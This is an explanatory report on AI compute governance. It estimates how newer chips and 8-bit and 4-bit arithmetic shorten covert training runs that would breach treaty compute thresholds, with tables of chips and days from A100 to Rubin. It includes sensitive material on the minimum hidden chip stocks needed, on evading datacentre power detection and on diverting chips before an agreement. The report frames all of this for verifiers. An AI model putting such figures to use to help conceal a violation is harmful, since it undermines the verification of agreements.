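# How faster AI chips and low-precision arithmetic shorten covert training runs, and what that means for verifying old and new chips

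## What covert training time is and why the chip generation changes it

Covert training time is the number of days a hidden stock of AI chips needs to complete a training run of a given size. It matters for proposed international agreements that would cap the computation anyone may use to train an AI model, because a party that secretly breaks the cap has to finish its run before the others notice and respond. Newer chips shorten this time by doing the same arithmetic faster, and developers can shorten it further by storing numbers in fewer bits.

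The proposals rely on large training runs lasting long enough for outsiders to have a chance to catch them in progress. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early design for monitoring AI development through its hardware, observed that these runs occupy hundreds or thousands of specialised processors for weeks or months. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, ask that verification give "early and reliable warning signs", where early means before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. How early the warning must come depends on how fast the violator's chips are.

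### What the chips do

A large language model is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and rules for combining them with an input. To train it, the developer feeds in text in short pieces called tokens. The network predicts the next token (the forward pass), and a second calculation works out how much each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass). Software then adjusts every parameter slightly, and the cycle repeats over trillions of tokens. Almost all of this work is multiplying large tables of numbers. An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for this arithmetic. The best-known examples are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips.

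A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP measure the size of a training run, and FLOP/s, or operations per second, measure the speed of a chip. For common types of language model, the European Commission's AI Office (2025) approximates the size of a training run as 6 × parameters × training tokens in its guidelines on the EU AI Act, because each token takes about two operations per parameter in the forward pass and about four in the backward pass. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

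A number format sets how many bits a chip uses to store each number. BF16, long the usual format for training, uses 16 bits, which allow 65,536 different patterns. FP8 uses 8 bits (256 patterns) and FP4 uses 4 (16 patterns). Shorter numbers need less memory and smaller multiplying circuits, so a chip with circuits for a short format can do more operations per second in that format. Shorter formats also cause more rounding error, which can spoil a training run. NVFP4 and MXFP4, two versions of FP4, limit the damage by giving each small block of numbers a shared scale factor.

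The AI Office tells developers to count all operations equally, whatever their number format. An 8-bit training run therefore reaches a legal threshold after the same number of operations as a 16-bit run, but in less time on a chip that performs 8-bit operations faster.

### Where agreements and laws set the limit

Regulators would rather limit what a model can do than how much computation went into training it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede that they would prefer this for their own draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation. They use computation as a proxy because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's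 Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) add that a developer can estimate a run's FLOP before starting it and third parties can check the figure.

Erben and colleagues note that the size of the initial training run predicts capability less well than it used to, because developers now get some of their gains from synthetic data and from extra computation when a model is in use. A FLOP limit is still useful for verification because it can be converted into a number of chips running for a number of days, and inspectors can look for chips.

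Existing and proposed limits on training compute span a factor of a thousand, and they do different things. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitor those above 10^22, and ban further training of existing models above 10^23. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 and bans nothing. Providers of models above it must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, manage systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes an outright ban at the same threshold. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish safety information and report critical incidents. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the thresholds in proposed agreements and identifies two bans at 10^27,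 in *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues and in Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. Both proposals would also require a licence from 10^25.

Current frontier training runs probably use between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10^25 FLOP. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated on 5 November 2026, the training computation of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Two years of growth at that rate would bring the total to about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. This estimate could easily be off by a factor of two or three in either direction, because the starting point is rounded and few developers publish the figures that would confirm it. If the trend holds, frontier runs will pass 10^27 FLOP in the second half of 2027.

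| Threshold (FLOP) | Where | Effect above it | Size relative to a frontier run of 2.5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | Ban | 1/250 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Notification and safety duties | 1/25 |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Ban | 1/25 |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | Publication and reporting duties | 2/5 |
| 10^27 | *A Narrow Path*; *Keep the Future Human* | Ban | 4 times larger |

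The last column implies that a stock of chips able to train a current frontier model in 90 days could, at the same efficiency, complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in under nine hours. Lower thresholds stop more dangerous work at an earlier stage, but they leave much less time to catch a well-equipped violator.

### The training-time formula

The AI Office's guidelines also give the calculation from the hardware side. The FLOP of a run equal the number of chips, times the seconds they run, times the peak speed of each chip, times the share of that peak that the run achieves. Solving for time and converting seconds into days gives covert training time:

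days = FLOP ÷ (chips × dense rate × utilisation × 86,400)

The FLOP count is the total compute used in the forbidden run. A verifier can start with the threshold above which runs are forbidden, because a run just over it is the smallest and quickest violation. A party that wants a model at the current frontier may need far more compute.

The number of chips includes only those working together on the training run. Hidden chips spread across many sites count in full only if the connections between the sites are fast enough to keep every chip busy.

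The dense rate is the chip's peak speed in the run's number format, without sparsity. Sparsity skips some of the multiplications and doubles many advertised speeds, but ordinary training runs seldom use it. Analysts often combine the chip count and the dense rate into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match the total peak speed of a mixed stock of chips.

Utilisation is the share of the dense rate that the run achieves in practice. It stays below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and because hardware fails. The AI Office uses 50% in its examples. A verifier cannot measure the utilisation of an undetected run, so the cautious approach is to assume a high value, which gives the shortest time. The last factor, 86,400, is the number of seconds in a day.

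The chip generation affects training time mainly through the dense rate. If utilisation stays the same, chips that are three times as fast let the same number finish in a third of the time, or a third as many finish in the same time. Epoch AI attributes the growth of frontier training to more chips in parallel, longer runs and better processors, all of which appear in the formula. A covert developer is less free than an open one to add chips or extend the run, because a larger installation is harder to conceal and a longer run gives others more time to notice. It therefore has the most to gain from better processors.

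The formula covers only the training run. Before the run, a party gathers chips and data, runs small experiments and makes failed attempts, and each of these gives others another chance to notice. A party can shorten the work by starting from an existing model whose parameters are public, which is why Scher and colleagues set a separate, lower limit for such further training.

Two of the drafts cap computing speed as well as total training compute, and dividing the compute cap by the speed cap gives a minimum duration for a run that reaches the compute cap. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, *A Narrow Path* bans training at 10^27 FLOP and caps speed at 10^19 FLOP/s, so a cluster would need at least 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to reach the ban. *Keep the Future Human* allows 10^20 FLOP/s, which cuts the minimum to about 116 days. These minimums protect the other parties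 only against clusters that respect the speed cap, because a hidden cluster can run as fast as its chips allow.

### The warning window

The warning window is the time from the start of a covert run to an effective response. A covert run succeeds if

covert training time < warning window

Setting the two sides equal and solving for the number of chips gives the minimum stock, the smallest number of chips of one type that can complete the run in time.

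*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies a related test to a pause between a leading and a following country. The time the leader takes to detect a secret advance and respond to it must be less than the time the follower needs to catch up. Gan assumes that each side's stock of computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause. The follower's catch-up time then falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two, even though the gap in capability has not changed. Detection after ten months would be soon enough at the start of the pause but too late a year into it. These numbers are illustrative and describe whole research programmes, where Gan assumes that four times the computation only doubles the pace. A single run of fixed size speeds up more, because four times the computing speed finishes it in a quarter of the time.

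Gan also separates deterring a violation from stopping one. Under the model's assumed payoffs, a 32% chance of detection within the window is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a party that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. The inequality above concerns only whether the others can stop the run, which is a more demanding standard than deterrence and does not depend on guesses about what a government values.

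No source establishes how long the warning window is. It may be very short where inspectors can measure a data centre's power supply. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports a statistical test that detects most disguised runs within a day. The strongest evasion in that study still went undetected after a day in about one run in seven, but it needed 93% more computation, which by the formula nearly doubles the training time. The test can't be used at a site that nobody knows about, where the window depends on intelligence work, informants and luck. Any response comes after detection, and the measures that Scher and colleagues list begin with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, which can take longer than many training runs.

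The calculations that follow assume a window of 90 days unless they give another figure. Their draft treaty, for comparison, would have each party update its register of chip clusters at least every 90 days, so a longer run would span at least one update, although an update would not by itself expose hidden chips that the party left out. The minimum stock of chips varies inversely with the window, so the violator needs three times as many if the others can respond within 30 days and half as many if they need 180.

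### Old stocks and new chips

A faster chip shortens a covert run only if the violator has it. Suppose a party hid a stock of A100s, Nvidia chips from 2020, and acquired no others afterwards. The later Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations would not shorten its training time. Shorter number formats such as FP8 and FP4 would also help little, because the A100 has no circuits for them. A verifier therefore has to find the old chips and keep the new ones from disappearing.

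In 2023, Shavit pointed out that hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use, many without the security features his monitoring scheme required, and that governments might be unable even to locate them. These chips limited how small a run the scheme could reliably detect. He expected the problem to fade gradually as newer chips outpaced them. Scher and colleagues argue that the old chips will still matter, because their absolute number stays large even if they become a small share of the total. They are right if the threshold is fixed, since a stock of chips that can perform 10^24 FLOP in 90 days can still do so when it represents a thousandth of the world's computing power, as long as the chips work.

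Better algorithms also shorten covert runs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. On that trend, an unchanged hidden stock of chips can train a more capable model every year. To keep the same capabilities out of reach, the parties to an agreement have to lower its threshold, and a covert run then takes less time to reach it.

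New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one firm, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and that only three produce the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need. If inspectors track every new chip from the factory onwards, they have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement takes effect. But losing track of new chips becomes more serious with each generation. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, so if the same small fraction of sales goes missing, a violator gets 2.5 times as much computing power as it would have a year earlier.

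Both problems arise in the months before an agreement takes effect. *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario for a US-China deal, considers a Chinese effort to divert chips that begins one year before the deal. It estimates, as quoted in the LessWrong thread *additional research for plan a*, that such an effort could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Most chips bought in that year would come from the generation then on sale, so a party that prepared late could enter the agreement with hidden chips as fast as the declared ones.

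## Counting the chips and days a training run needs, from A100 to Rubin

How much a party gains from hiding newer chips depends on each chip's dense rate and the utilisation it reaches in practice. At 16 bits and 40% utilisation, a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 927,000 chip-days on A100s, 293,000 on H100s, 129,000 on B200s and 72,000 on Rubins, where a chip-day is one chip running for one day. To finish within 90 days, a party would need roughly 10,300 A100s, 3,250 H100s, 1,430 B200s or 800 Rubins. Misreading a datasheet can double a chip's apparent speed, and published utilisation figures differ by a factor of three or more.

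### Finding the dense rate

Manufacturers list peak speeds in TFLOPS (trillions of operations per second) or PFLOPS (a thousand times larger). The verifier needs the datasheet row for BF16 or for FP16, an older 16-bit format that runs at the same speed as BF16 on NVIDIA's and AMD's chips. The verifier then has to check whether the figure includes sparsity and how many chips it covers.

NVIDIA's sparsity feature works only when two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero, a pattern that ordinary training does not produce. NVIDIA's A100 datasheet lists both the dense rate, 312 TFLOPS, and the sparse rate, 624. Its H100 datasheet (NVIDIA, 2023) lists only the sparse rate, 1,979 TFLOPS, with a footnote saying that the figure assumes sparsity. The dense rate is half that, about 989. Dividing the H100's sparse rate by the A100's dense rate gives a 6.3-fold improvement, but comparing the two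 dense rates gives the correct figure of 3.2-fold.

Some documents mix the two conventions. NVIDIA's page for its HGX boards, which carry eight GPUs each, lists 36 PFLOPS for a board of B200s and 32 for a board of Rubins. The newer chip looks slower because only the B200 figure includes sparsity. Halving that figure and dividing both by eight gives 2,250 TFLOP/s for a B200 and 4,000 for a Rubin. An older Italian copy of the page lists 64 PFLOPS for the same Rubin board, twice the current figure, so a verifier should record which version of a page a number came from.

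The other source of error is the unit a listed speed refers to. A die is a single piece of silicon. A package joins one or more dies with their memory, and buyers usually call the package a chip or GPU. Manufacturers also sell packages in pairs, on boards and in racks, and list a speed for each. In the Vera Rubin datasheet of June 2026, NVIDIA lists 4 PFLOPS for one Rubin GPU, 8 for a module with two, 32 for a board with eight and 288 for a rack with 72. These figures agree with one another, but older documents are less consistent. The 2023 edition of the H100 datasheet lists 3,958 TFLOPS for the H100 NVL version, and a later edition from NVIDIA lists 1,671. The earlier figure is exactly twice the rate of the standard H100, almost certainly because the column covered a linked pair of cards.

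Device counts reported by software can mislead in the same way. According to Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, the documentation for its seventh-generation chip, each chip contains two dies that software lists as separate devices. A machine with four chips therefore reports eight devices. An inspector who multiplied that count by the rate per chip would get twice the operator's real computing power.

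One product name can also cover chips of different speeds. The PCIe version of the H100, which plugs into an ordinary server slot, has a dense rate of about 757 TFLOP/s, so a party would need 31% more of them than of the standard SXM version. The B200 is slightly faster in NVIDIA's GB200 racks than on an HGX board. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) calculates its rate in the racks as 2,500 TFLOP/s by taking the 360 PFLOPS that NVIDIA specifies for a rack, halving it to exclude sparsity, and dividing by 72 GPUs. OpenZeka's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, a partner's copy of the specifications, lists the same 360 PFLOPS for the rack that holds B300s.

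| Chip | 16-bit figure in the manufacturer's document | Dense 16-bit rate per chip (TFLOP/s) | Relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 312 dense, 624 sparse | 312 | 0.32 |
| NVIDIA H100 SXM | 1,979 sparse | 989 | 1 |
| NVIDIA H200 | Same processor die as the H100 | 989 | 1 |
| NVIDIA B200 (HGX) | 36,000 sparse for eight | 2,250 | 2.3 |
| NVIDIA B300 (HGX) | 36,000 sparse for eight | 2,250 | 2.3 |
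| NVIDIA Rubin | 4,000 dense | 4,000 | 4.0 |
| Google TPU7x | 2,307 | 2,307 | 2.3 |
| AMD MI355X | 2,500 dense, 5,000 sparse | 2,500 | 2.5 |

The H200 and B300 are no faster at 16 bits than the H100 and B200, respectively. The H200 has better memory, and the B300 has more memory and faster 4-bit arithmetic. On its page *NVIDIA DGX Station GB300*, the reseller Scan advertises boards of B200s and B300s as more than twice as fast as a board of H200s, which fits the ratio of 2.3. AMD's MI355X, launched in June 2025, is 11% faster than a B200 on an HGX board and as fast as one in a GB200 rack.

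The table uses Google's TPU7x instead of its newer training chip, the TPU 8t, because Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, give only the TPU 8t's 4-bit peak of 12.6 PFLOPS. Its 16-bit peak would be about 3,150 TFLOP/s if speed halves each time the length of the numbers doubles, but that is a guess. Rubin's figures are official, but NVIDIA still labelled them preliminary in June. A newer NVIDIA page lists the rack as available, with a lower memory speed and the same 16-bit rate.

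Even when read correctly, a chip's advertised peak speed can differ from the speed it reaches in practice. NVIDIA calculates the A100's peak from its boost clock, the highest speed at which the chip is designed to run. *LLMQ* (2025), a study of training on cheaper GPUs, timed single large multiplications and found that NVIDIA's L40S server card reached only about three quarters of its advertised rate, while a consumer card, the RTX 4090, reached 103%. These cards matter little for large training runs, but the test is easy to repeat on any declared chip whose datasheet looks doubtful.

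### Utilisation in published runs

The usual measure of utilisation is model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) defines it as tokens processed per second, times the operations the model requires per token, divided by the chip's peak rate in the number format used. Developers often have chips discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later. This keeps the chips busy but lowers MFU, which counts only the operations the model requires. The "GPU utilisation" on a monitoring dashboard is a different quantity, which can stay high while the chip waits for data from memory. An inspector who put a dashboard reading of 95% into the training-time formula would badly underestimate how long the run takes.

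Utilisation varies widely between published runs on the same type of chip. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on a family of Romanian language models, trained every model on the same four H100s. The mid-sized models reached about 50% utilisation. The smallest, with 160 million parameters, processed the most tokens per second but reached only about an eighth of the chips' available speed, because small models give a large chip too little work in each step. *Mecellem Models* (2026) describes training Turkish legal models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on up to 400 H100s in a Spanish supercomputer, at a median utilisation of about 20% and 19% respectively. These models were also small, and the developers split the work across up to 100 times as many chips, which probably left each chip with little to calculate between exchanges of data.

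Utilisation tends to fall as a cluster grows, mainly because of communication between chips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, estimates that 64 GPUs sharing out a model's parameters lose 10–15% to communication. It adds that scheduling a job at random across a 512-GPU cluster can slow it two- or threefold through network congestion. The handbook's rule of thumb is to aim for utilisation above 40%.

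Communication cannot explain the low figures on the newest chips, at least in small clusters. *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (2026) reports further training of a model with 32.76 billion parameters in BF16. Sixteen B300s processed 53,000 tokens a second, which is about 29% of their dense peak at six operations per parameter per token. The speed per chip was only 1% higher with four chips, and moving the training data from network storage to local disks made no difference, so most of the loss must have occurred within the chips or in the software that fed them. Immature software is a plausible cause, because engineers need time to rewrite the basic routines for each new design, but the report does not test this separately.

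A B300 run described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reached 21% only after its developers had optimised the training software. The run also took a while to get back to full speed after each interruption, which lowered the average to 18%, a loss of one seventh. Runs on larger clusters are likely to restart more often because there are more parts that can fail.

| Chips | Run | Utilisation | Sustained rate per chip (TFLOP/s) |
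|---|---|---|---|
| 8 A100s | 7-billion-parameter example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* | 57% | 178 |
| 16 A100s | 13-billion-parameter example in the same handbook | 52% | 162 |
| 4 H100s | *Neurograf v1*, mid-sized models | about 50% | about 495 |
| Up to 400 H100s | *Mecellem Models* | 19–21% | 185–205 |
| 16 B300s | *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* | about 29% | about 650 |
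| B300s | *Beam Model Technical Report*, steady running | 21% | 473 |
| B300s | The same run, including restarts | 18% | 405 |

These percentages are not strictly comparable, because developers count the required operations differently. The simple rule of six operations per parameter leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others in the text. The Beam developers also leave it out, since it made up only about 2% of their total. For the 8-billion-parameter model in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, which reads 8,192 tokens at a time, the standard allowance for attention raises both the operation count and the reported utilisation by 29% at the same speed. Counting differences may also partly explain the handbook's A100 figures. It reports utilisation of 57% and 52%, but its printed speeds of 3,200 and 1,750 tokens per second per GPU give only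 43% and 44% by the simple rule. A verifier should therefore use the same rule to calculate the size of a run and its utilisation. Otherwise, the estimated number of days will be wrong by the same factor as the mismatch.

Developers already use measured utilisation to compare their training compute with a legal threshold. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an Italian model trained on up to 512 GPUs, multiplies the chips' peak rate by the utilisation observed in each main phase of training. Utilisation averaged about 21% in the longest phase and peaked at 31%. The total is 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Assuming 40% utilisation in the longest phase would have nearly doubled the estimate for that phase.

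For a hidden run, 40% is a reasonable central assumption. The handbook recommends it as a minimum target, and *The Robot Data Factory* (2026), which estimates the computation needed to train robots, also uses 40% of 2,250 TFLOP/s for the B200 and B300. This is well above the 18–29% in the B300 runs, but those were small or first-time efforts, and a government that had prepared a violation for years could hire better engineers.

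### Chips and days at 16 bits

The formula gives these results with the dense rates and 40% utilisation. The H200 has the same values as the H100, and the B300 has the same values as the B200.

| Chip | Chip-days for 10^25 FLOP | Chips for 10^24 in 90 days | Chips for 10^25 in 90 days | Chips for 10^26 in 90 days | Days for 10^25 with 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 927,000 | 1,030 | 10,300 | 103,000 | 93 |
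| H100 | 293,000 | 325 | 3,250 | 32,500 | 29 |
| B200 | 129,000 | 143 | 1,430 | 14,300 | 13 |
| TPU7x | 125,000 | 139 | 1,390 | 13,900 | 13 |
| MI355X | 116,000 | 129 | 1,290 | 12,900 | 12 |
| Rubin | 72,000 | 80 | 800 | 8,000 | 7 |

In the B200 row, for example, one chip sustains 40% of 2,250 TFLOP/s, or 9 × 10^14 operations per second, which comes to 7.8 × 10^19 operations per day. A run of 10^25 operations therefore needs 129,000 chip-days. The party can use 1,430 chips for 90 days or 10,000 chips for 13 days.

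Doubling the number of chips halves the training time as long as utilisation does not fall when the cluster grows. *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* reports that one pass through the data took about 84 GPU-hours on 4, 8 or 16 chips, so each doubling roughly halved the time. At thousands of chips, communication and failures cause larger losses, so doubling the cluster will usually save somewhat less than half the time.

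With 10,000 chips and a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the chip generation determines whether other parties could stop the run. A100s would need 93 days, just missing the 90-day window, while H100s would finish in a month and Rubins in a week. At 10^24, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, even A100s would need only nine days, and Rubins about 17 hours. At 10^26, Rubins are the only NVIDIA chips that could finish inside the window, in 72 days. B200s would take 129 days and A100s more than two and a half years.

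NVIDIA is working with a Japanese company, Noetra, on a data centre with 27,500 Rubin GPUs. On these assumptions, the data centre could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in less than three days and a run of 10^26 FLOP in 26 days. A violator would need about 3% of its chips to complete the smaller run in 90 days.

Utilisation affects these results nearly as much as a change of chip generation. Doubling utilisation from 25% to 50% halves the number of chips needed, while replacing H100s with B200s divides that number by 2.3.

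| Chips for 10^25 FLOP in 90 days | At 25% | At 40% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 16,500 | 10,300 | 8,200 |
| H100 | 5,200 | 3,250 | 2,600 |
| B200 | 2,300 | 1,430 | 1,140 |
| Rubin | 1,290 | 800 | 640 |

With 10,000 A100s, the run would finish within the window at 50%, taking 74 days, but miss it at 25%, taking 148. A cautious verifier should therefore base its search on the 50% column, which puts the minimum stock a fifth below the central estimate. The 25% column better reflects what an inexperienced team would achieve with newly received chips.

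### Advertised gains and measured gains

Dense rates improved 3.2-fold from the A100 to the H100, 2.3-fold from the H100 to the B200 and 1.8-fold from the B200 to Rubin. NVIDIA advertises larger gains in training. A chart in the later edition of its H100 datasheet shows H100s training GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, four times as fast as A100s. For a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of its network, the chart shows a fivefold gain, or ninefold with an additional fast network between the chips. The H100 cluster also had a newer general network than the A100 cluster, so the chart compares whole systems. Some of the gain probably came from FP8, which the A100 does not support.

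NVIDIA projects that training a mixture-of-experts model will take a quarter as many Rubin GPUs as GPUs of the previous generation. It attributes this to a fourfold increase in 4-bit training speed, more memory and faster links. A developer who stays at 16 bits gets none of the 4-bit gain and, going by the chips' dense 16-bit rates, would still need 56% as many Rubins as B200s. NVIDIA's projection should not replace this 16-bit ratio until someone has measured the reduction.

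Measured runs do not yet show how much of the gain developers obtain. Depending on which of the utilisation figures above are compared, B300s appear slower than H100s (473 TFLOP/s in the Beam run against about 495 in Neurograf's best) or more than three times as fast (650 against 185–205 for the Turkish models). The models, software and engineers differed between runs, so a fair test needs the same model at the same scale on both chips.

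MLPerf Training, the industry's standard benchmark, comes close to this. Entrants train a specified model to a specified quality, and the organisers publish how long each system took. But entrants choose their number formats, and those with newer chips tend to use shorter ones. The measured speedup between two generations then comes from both faster circuits and shorter numbers, so it overstates what a developer would gain at 16 bits. To test the ratios in the specification table, a verifier should compare only entries with the same model, number format and number of chips.

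### Gains per die and per dollar

Part of the improvement since the H100 comes from putting more silicon into each package. The A100 and H100 each have one large processor die, and the B200 and Rubin have two. The dense rate per die is 312 TFLOP/s for the A100, 989 for the H100, 1,125 for the B200 and 2,000 for Rubin. The B200 is therefore 2.3 times as fast as the H100 per chip but only 14% faster per die. A training run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days needs at least about 10,300 A100 dies, 3,250 H100 dies, 2,860 B200 dies or 1,610 Rubin dies.

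Transistor counts lead to a similar conclusion. The A100 has 54 billion transistors, according to a presentation by ALCF (2021), a supercomputing centre at Argonne National Laboratory. PNY's *NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU* gives 80 billion for the H100, and Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives 336 billion for Rubin. The dense 16-bit rate per billion transistors doubled from 5.8 TFLOP/s in the A100 to 12.4 in the H100, but is 11.9 in Rubin. AMD's MI355X, with 185 billion transistors, reaches 13.5. NVIDIA has used much of the additional circuitry for other purposes, mainly shorter number formats.

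The measure a verifier needs depends on what it is counting. Inspectors searching a building count packages, and one B200 package is as fast as 2.3 H100s at 16 bits. Analysts estimating a hidden stock from a factory's output count wafers or dies. The same number of good dies makes half as many B200s as H100s, with only 14% more combined speed at 16 bits.

Price matters to a violator with a limited budget. A B200 delivers more 16-bit computation per dollar than an H100 only if it costs less than 2.3 times as much, and a Rubin delivers more than a B200 only if it costs less than 1.8 times as much. Gupta and Mugazambi claim up to 2.7 times as much training performance per dollar for the TPU 8t as for the TPU7x, but they don't give a number format, so we can't apply their figure to 16-bit computation. A government preparing a violation may care less about price than about how many chips it can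 obtain and hide, in which case the gain per chip matters more than the gain per dollar.

The historical trend also describes chips' peak speeds rather than the speeds developers achieve in training. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman (2024) found that 16-bit performance rose by 36% a year, and attributed this to higher transistor counts, other manufacturing improvements and designs specialised for AI. Epoch AI, which published the analysis, takes most of the performance figures in its hardware database from datasheets, which list peak speeds.

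NVIDIA's leading chips have improved faster than Rahman's trend of 36% a year. From the A100 in 2020 to Rubin in 2026, the dense rate rose 12.8-fold, or about 53% a year. Per die, it rose 6.4-fold, or 36% a year. The exact match with Rahman's figure is partly luck, because his trend covers many manufacturers, but it shows how much the second die contributed. Someone extending the 36% trend from the A100 would have expected a 2026 chip to reach about 2,000 TFLOP/s, half Rubin's speed, and would have overestimated the minimum stock of current chips by a factor of two.

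## How much time 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic saves

Training in 8 bits instead of 16 probably makes a run about 1.5 times as fast, and training in 4 bits on B200s about twice as fast. The chips' peak speeds are two times higher at 8 bits and four times higher at 4, but part of every training step doesn't get faster with shorter numbers. On these estimates, a party with B200s could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days with about 680 chips in 4 bits, instead of 1,430 in 16. A party with A100s, which lack circuits for either shorter format, would still need about 10,300. Developers have published good evidence that training in short formats can produce good models, but much less evidence of how many days it saves.

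### What short numbers save and what they lose

Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory, so an H100's peak speed in FP8 is twice its peak in BF16. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) lists FP8 as twice as fast as BF16 on both the GB200 and the GB300, which carry Blackwell B200 and B300 chips respectively. It lists FP4 as four times as fast as BF16 on the GB200 and six times as fast on the GB300.

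Numbers with fewer bits are also less precise. An FP4 number has a sign and one of only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. The chip has to round everything else, so 2.4 becomes 2, an error of 17%. A value of 50 overflows, meaning it exceeds the largest number in the format, and the closest value the chip can store is 6. Any magnitude below 0.25 becomes zero.

Rounding to zero is especially harmful to gradients, the numbers from the backward pass that determine how far the software adjusts each parameter. Most gradients are tiny, and they tend to shrink as training goes on. When a gradient is rounded to zero, that step contributes nothing to training its parameter. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient Pre-training*, found that in a small language model, FP4 turned 8.6% more of the gradients into zeros than FP8 or 16-bit formats did, and about 18% more of the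 activations, the intermediate values that one layer passes to the next.

Scale factors reduce these errors. Before rounding, the software divides every number in a block by the same factor, so that the largest becomes 6, the top of the FP4 range. It stores the factor beside the block and multiplies by it afterwards. If a block holds four gradients and the largest is 0.030, the scale factor is 0.030 ÷ 6 = 0.005.

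| Gradient | Divided by 0.005 | Nearest FP4 value | Multiplied by 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.030 | 6 | 6 | 0.030 |
| −0.012 | −2.4 | −2 | −0.010 |
| 0.006 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.005 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Without the scale factor, all four gradients would have become zero. The factor keeps three of them nonzero, though two of those have an error of 17%. But a single outlier can undo this benefit. If the first gradient were 0.300, the factor would be 0.05, and the other three gradients would round to zero.

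Smaller blocks limit the damage, since an outlier affects only its neighbours. MXFP4 gives each block of 32 numbers a scale factor, and NVFP4 gives one to each block of 16. MXFP4's scale factors must be powers of two. If the largest number in a block is slightly above 3, the ideal factor is slightly above 0.5, but MXFP4 has to round it up to 1, which leaves the values 4 and 6 unused. NVFP4 stores its factors as 8-bit numbers with fractions, which fit more closely, and adds a 32-bit factor for the whole table of numbers to keep the block factors within range. With block factors included, MXFP4 takes 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 takes 4.5.

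### FP8 and the DeepSeek-V3 recipe

NVIDIA introduced FP8 circuits with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The best-documented large training run to use them produced DeepSeek-V3. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained this model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, by the usual rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token.

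The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains how DeepSeek used FP8 without degrading the model. Most of the computation in training is in linear layers, which multiply activations by a matrix of parameters. Each layer needs three matrix multiplications per step: one in the forward pass, one to pass the error back to the previous layer, and one to calculate the gradients of the layer's parameters. DeepSeek ran all three in FP8 and stored the results in BF16 or in FP32, a 32-bit format.

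It kept longer formats for the parts of the network that are sensitive to rounding or need little compute. These include attention, the first and last layers, and the router that decides which part of the network handles each token. The master copy of the parameters stayed in FP32 because a single training step changes a parameter very slightly, and a short format would often round that change to zero.

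DeepSeek gave each strip of 128 activations and each 128-by-128 block of parameters its own scale factor. Activations need the finer grouping because they contain more troublesome outliers, and training became unstable when the engineers grouped them in square blocks too. The software calculated each factor from the current numbers, whereas some earlier methods estimated it from the largest values in previous steps.

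The engineers also had to work around the H800's imprecise addition in FP8. Multiplying two tables means adding up thousands of products, and the chip keeps only about 14 bits of the running total. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached almost 2%. DeepSeek's software therefore moves the running total into FP32 after every 128 products. One group of threads does this while another continues multiplying, which avoids most of the delay.

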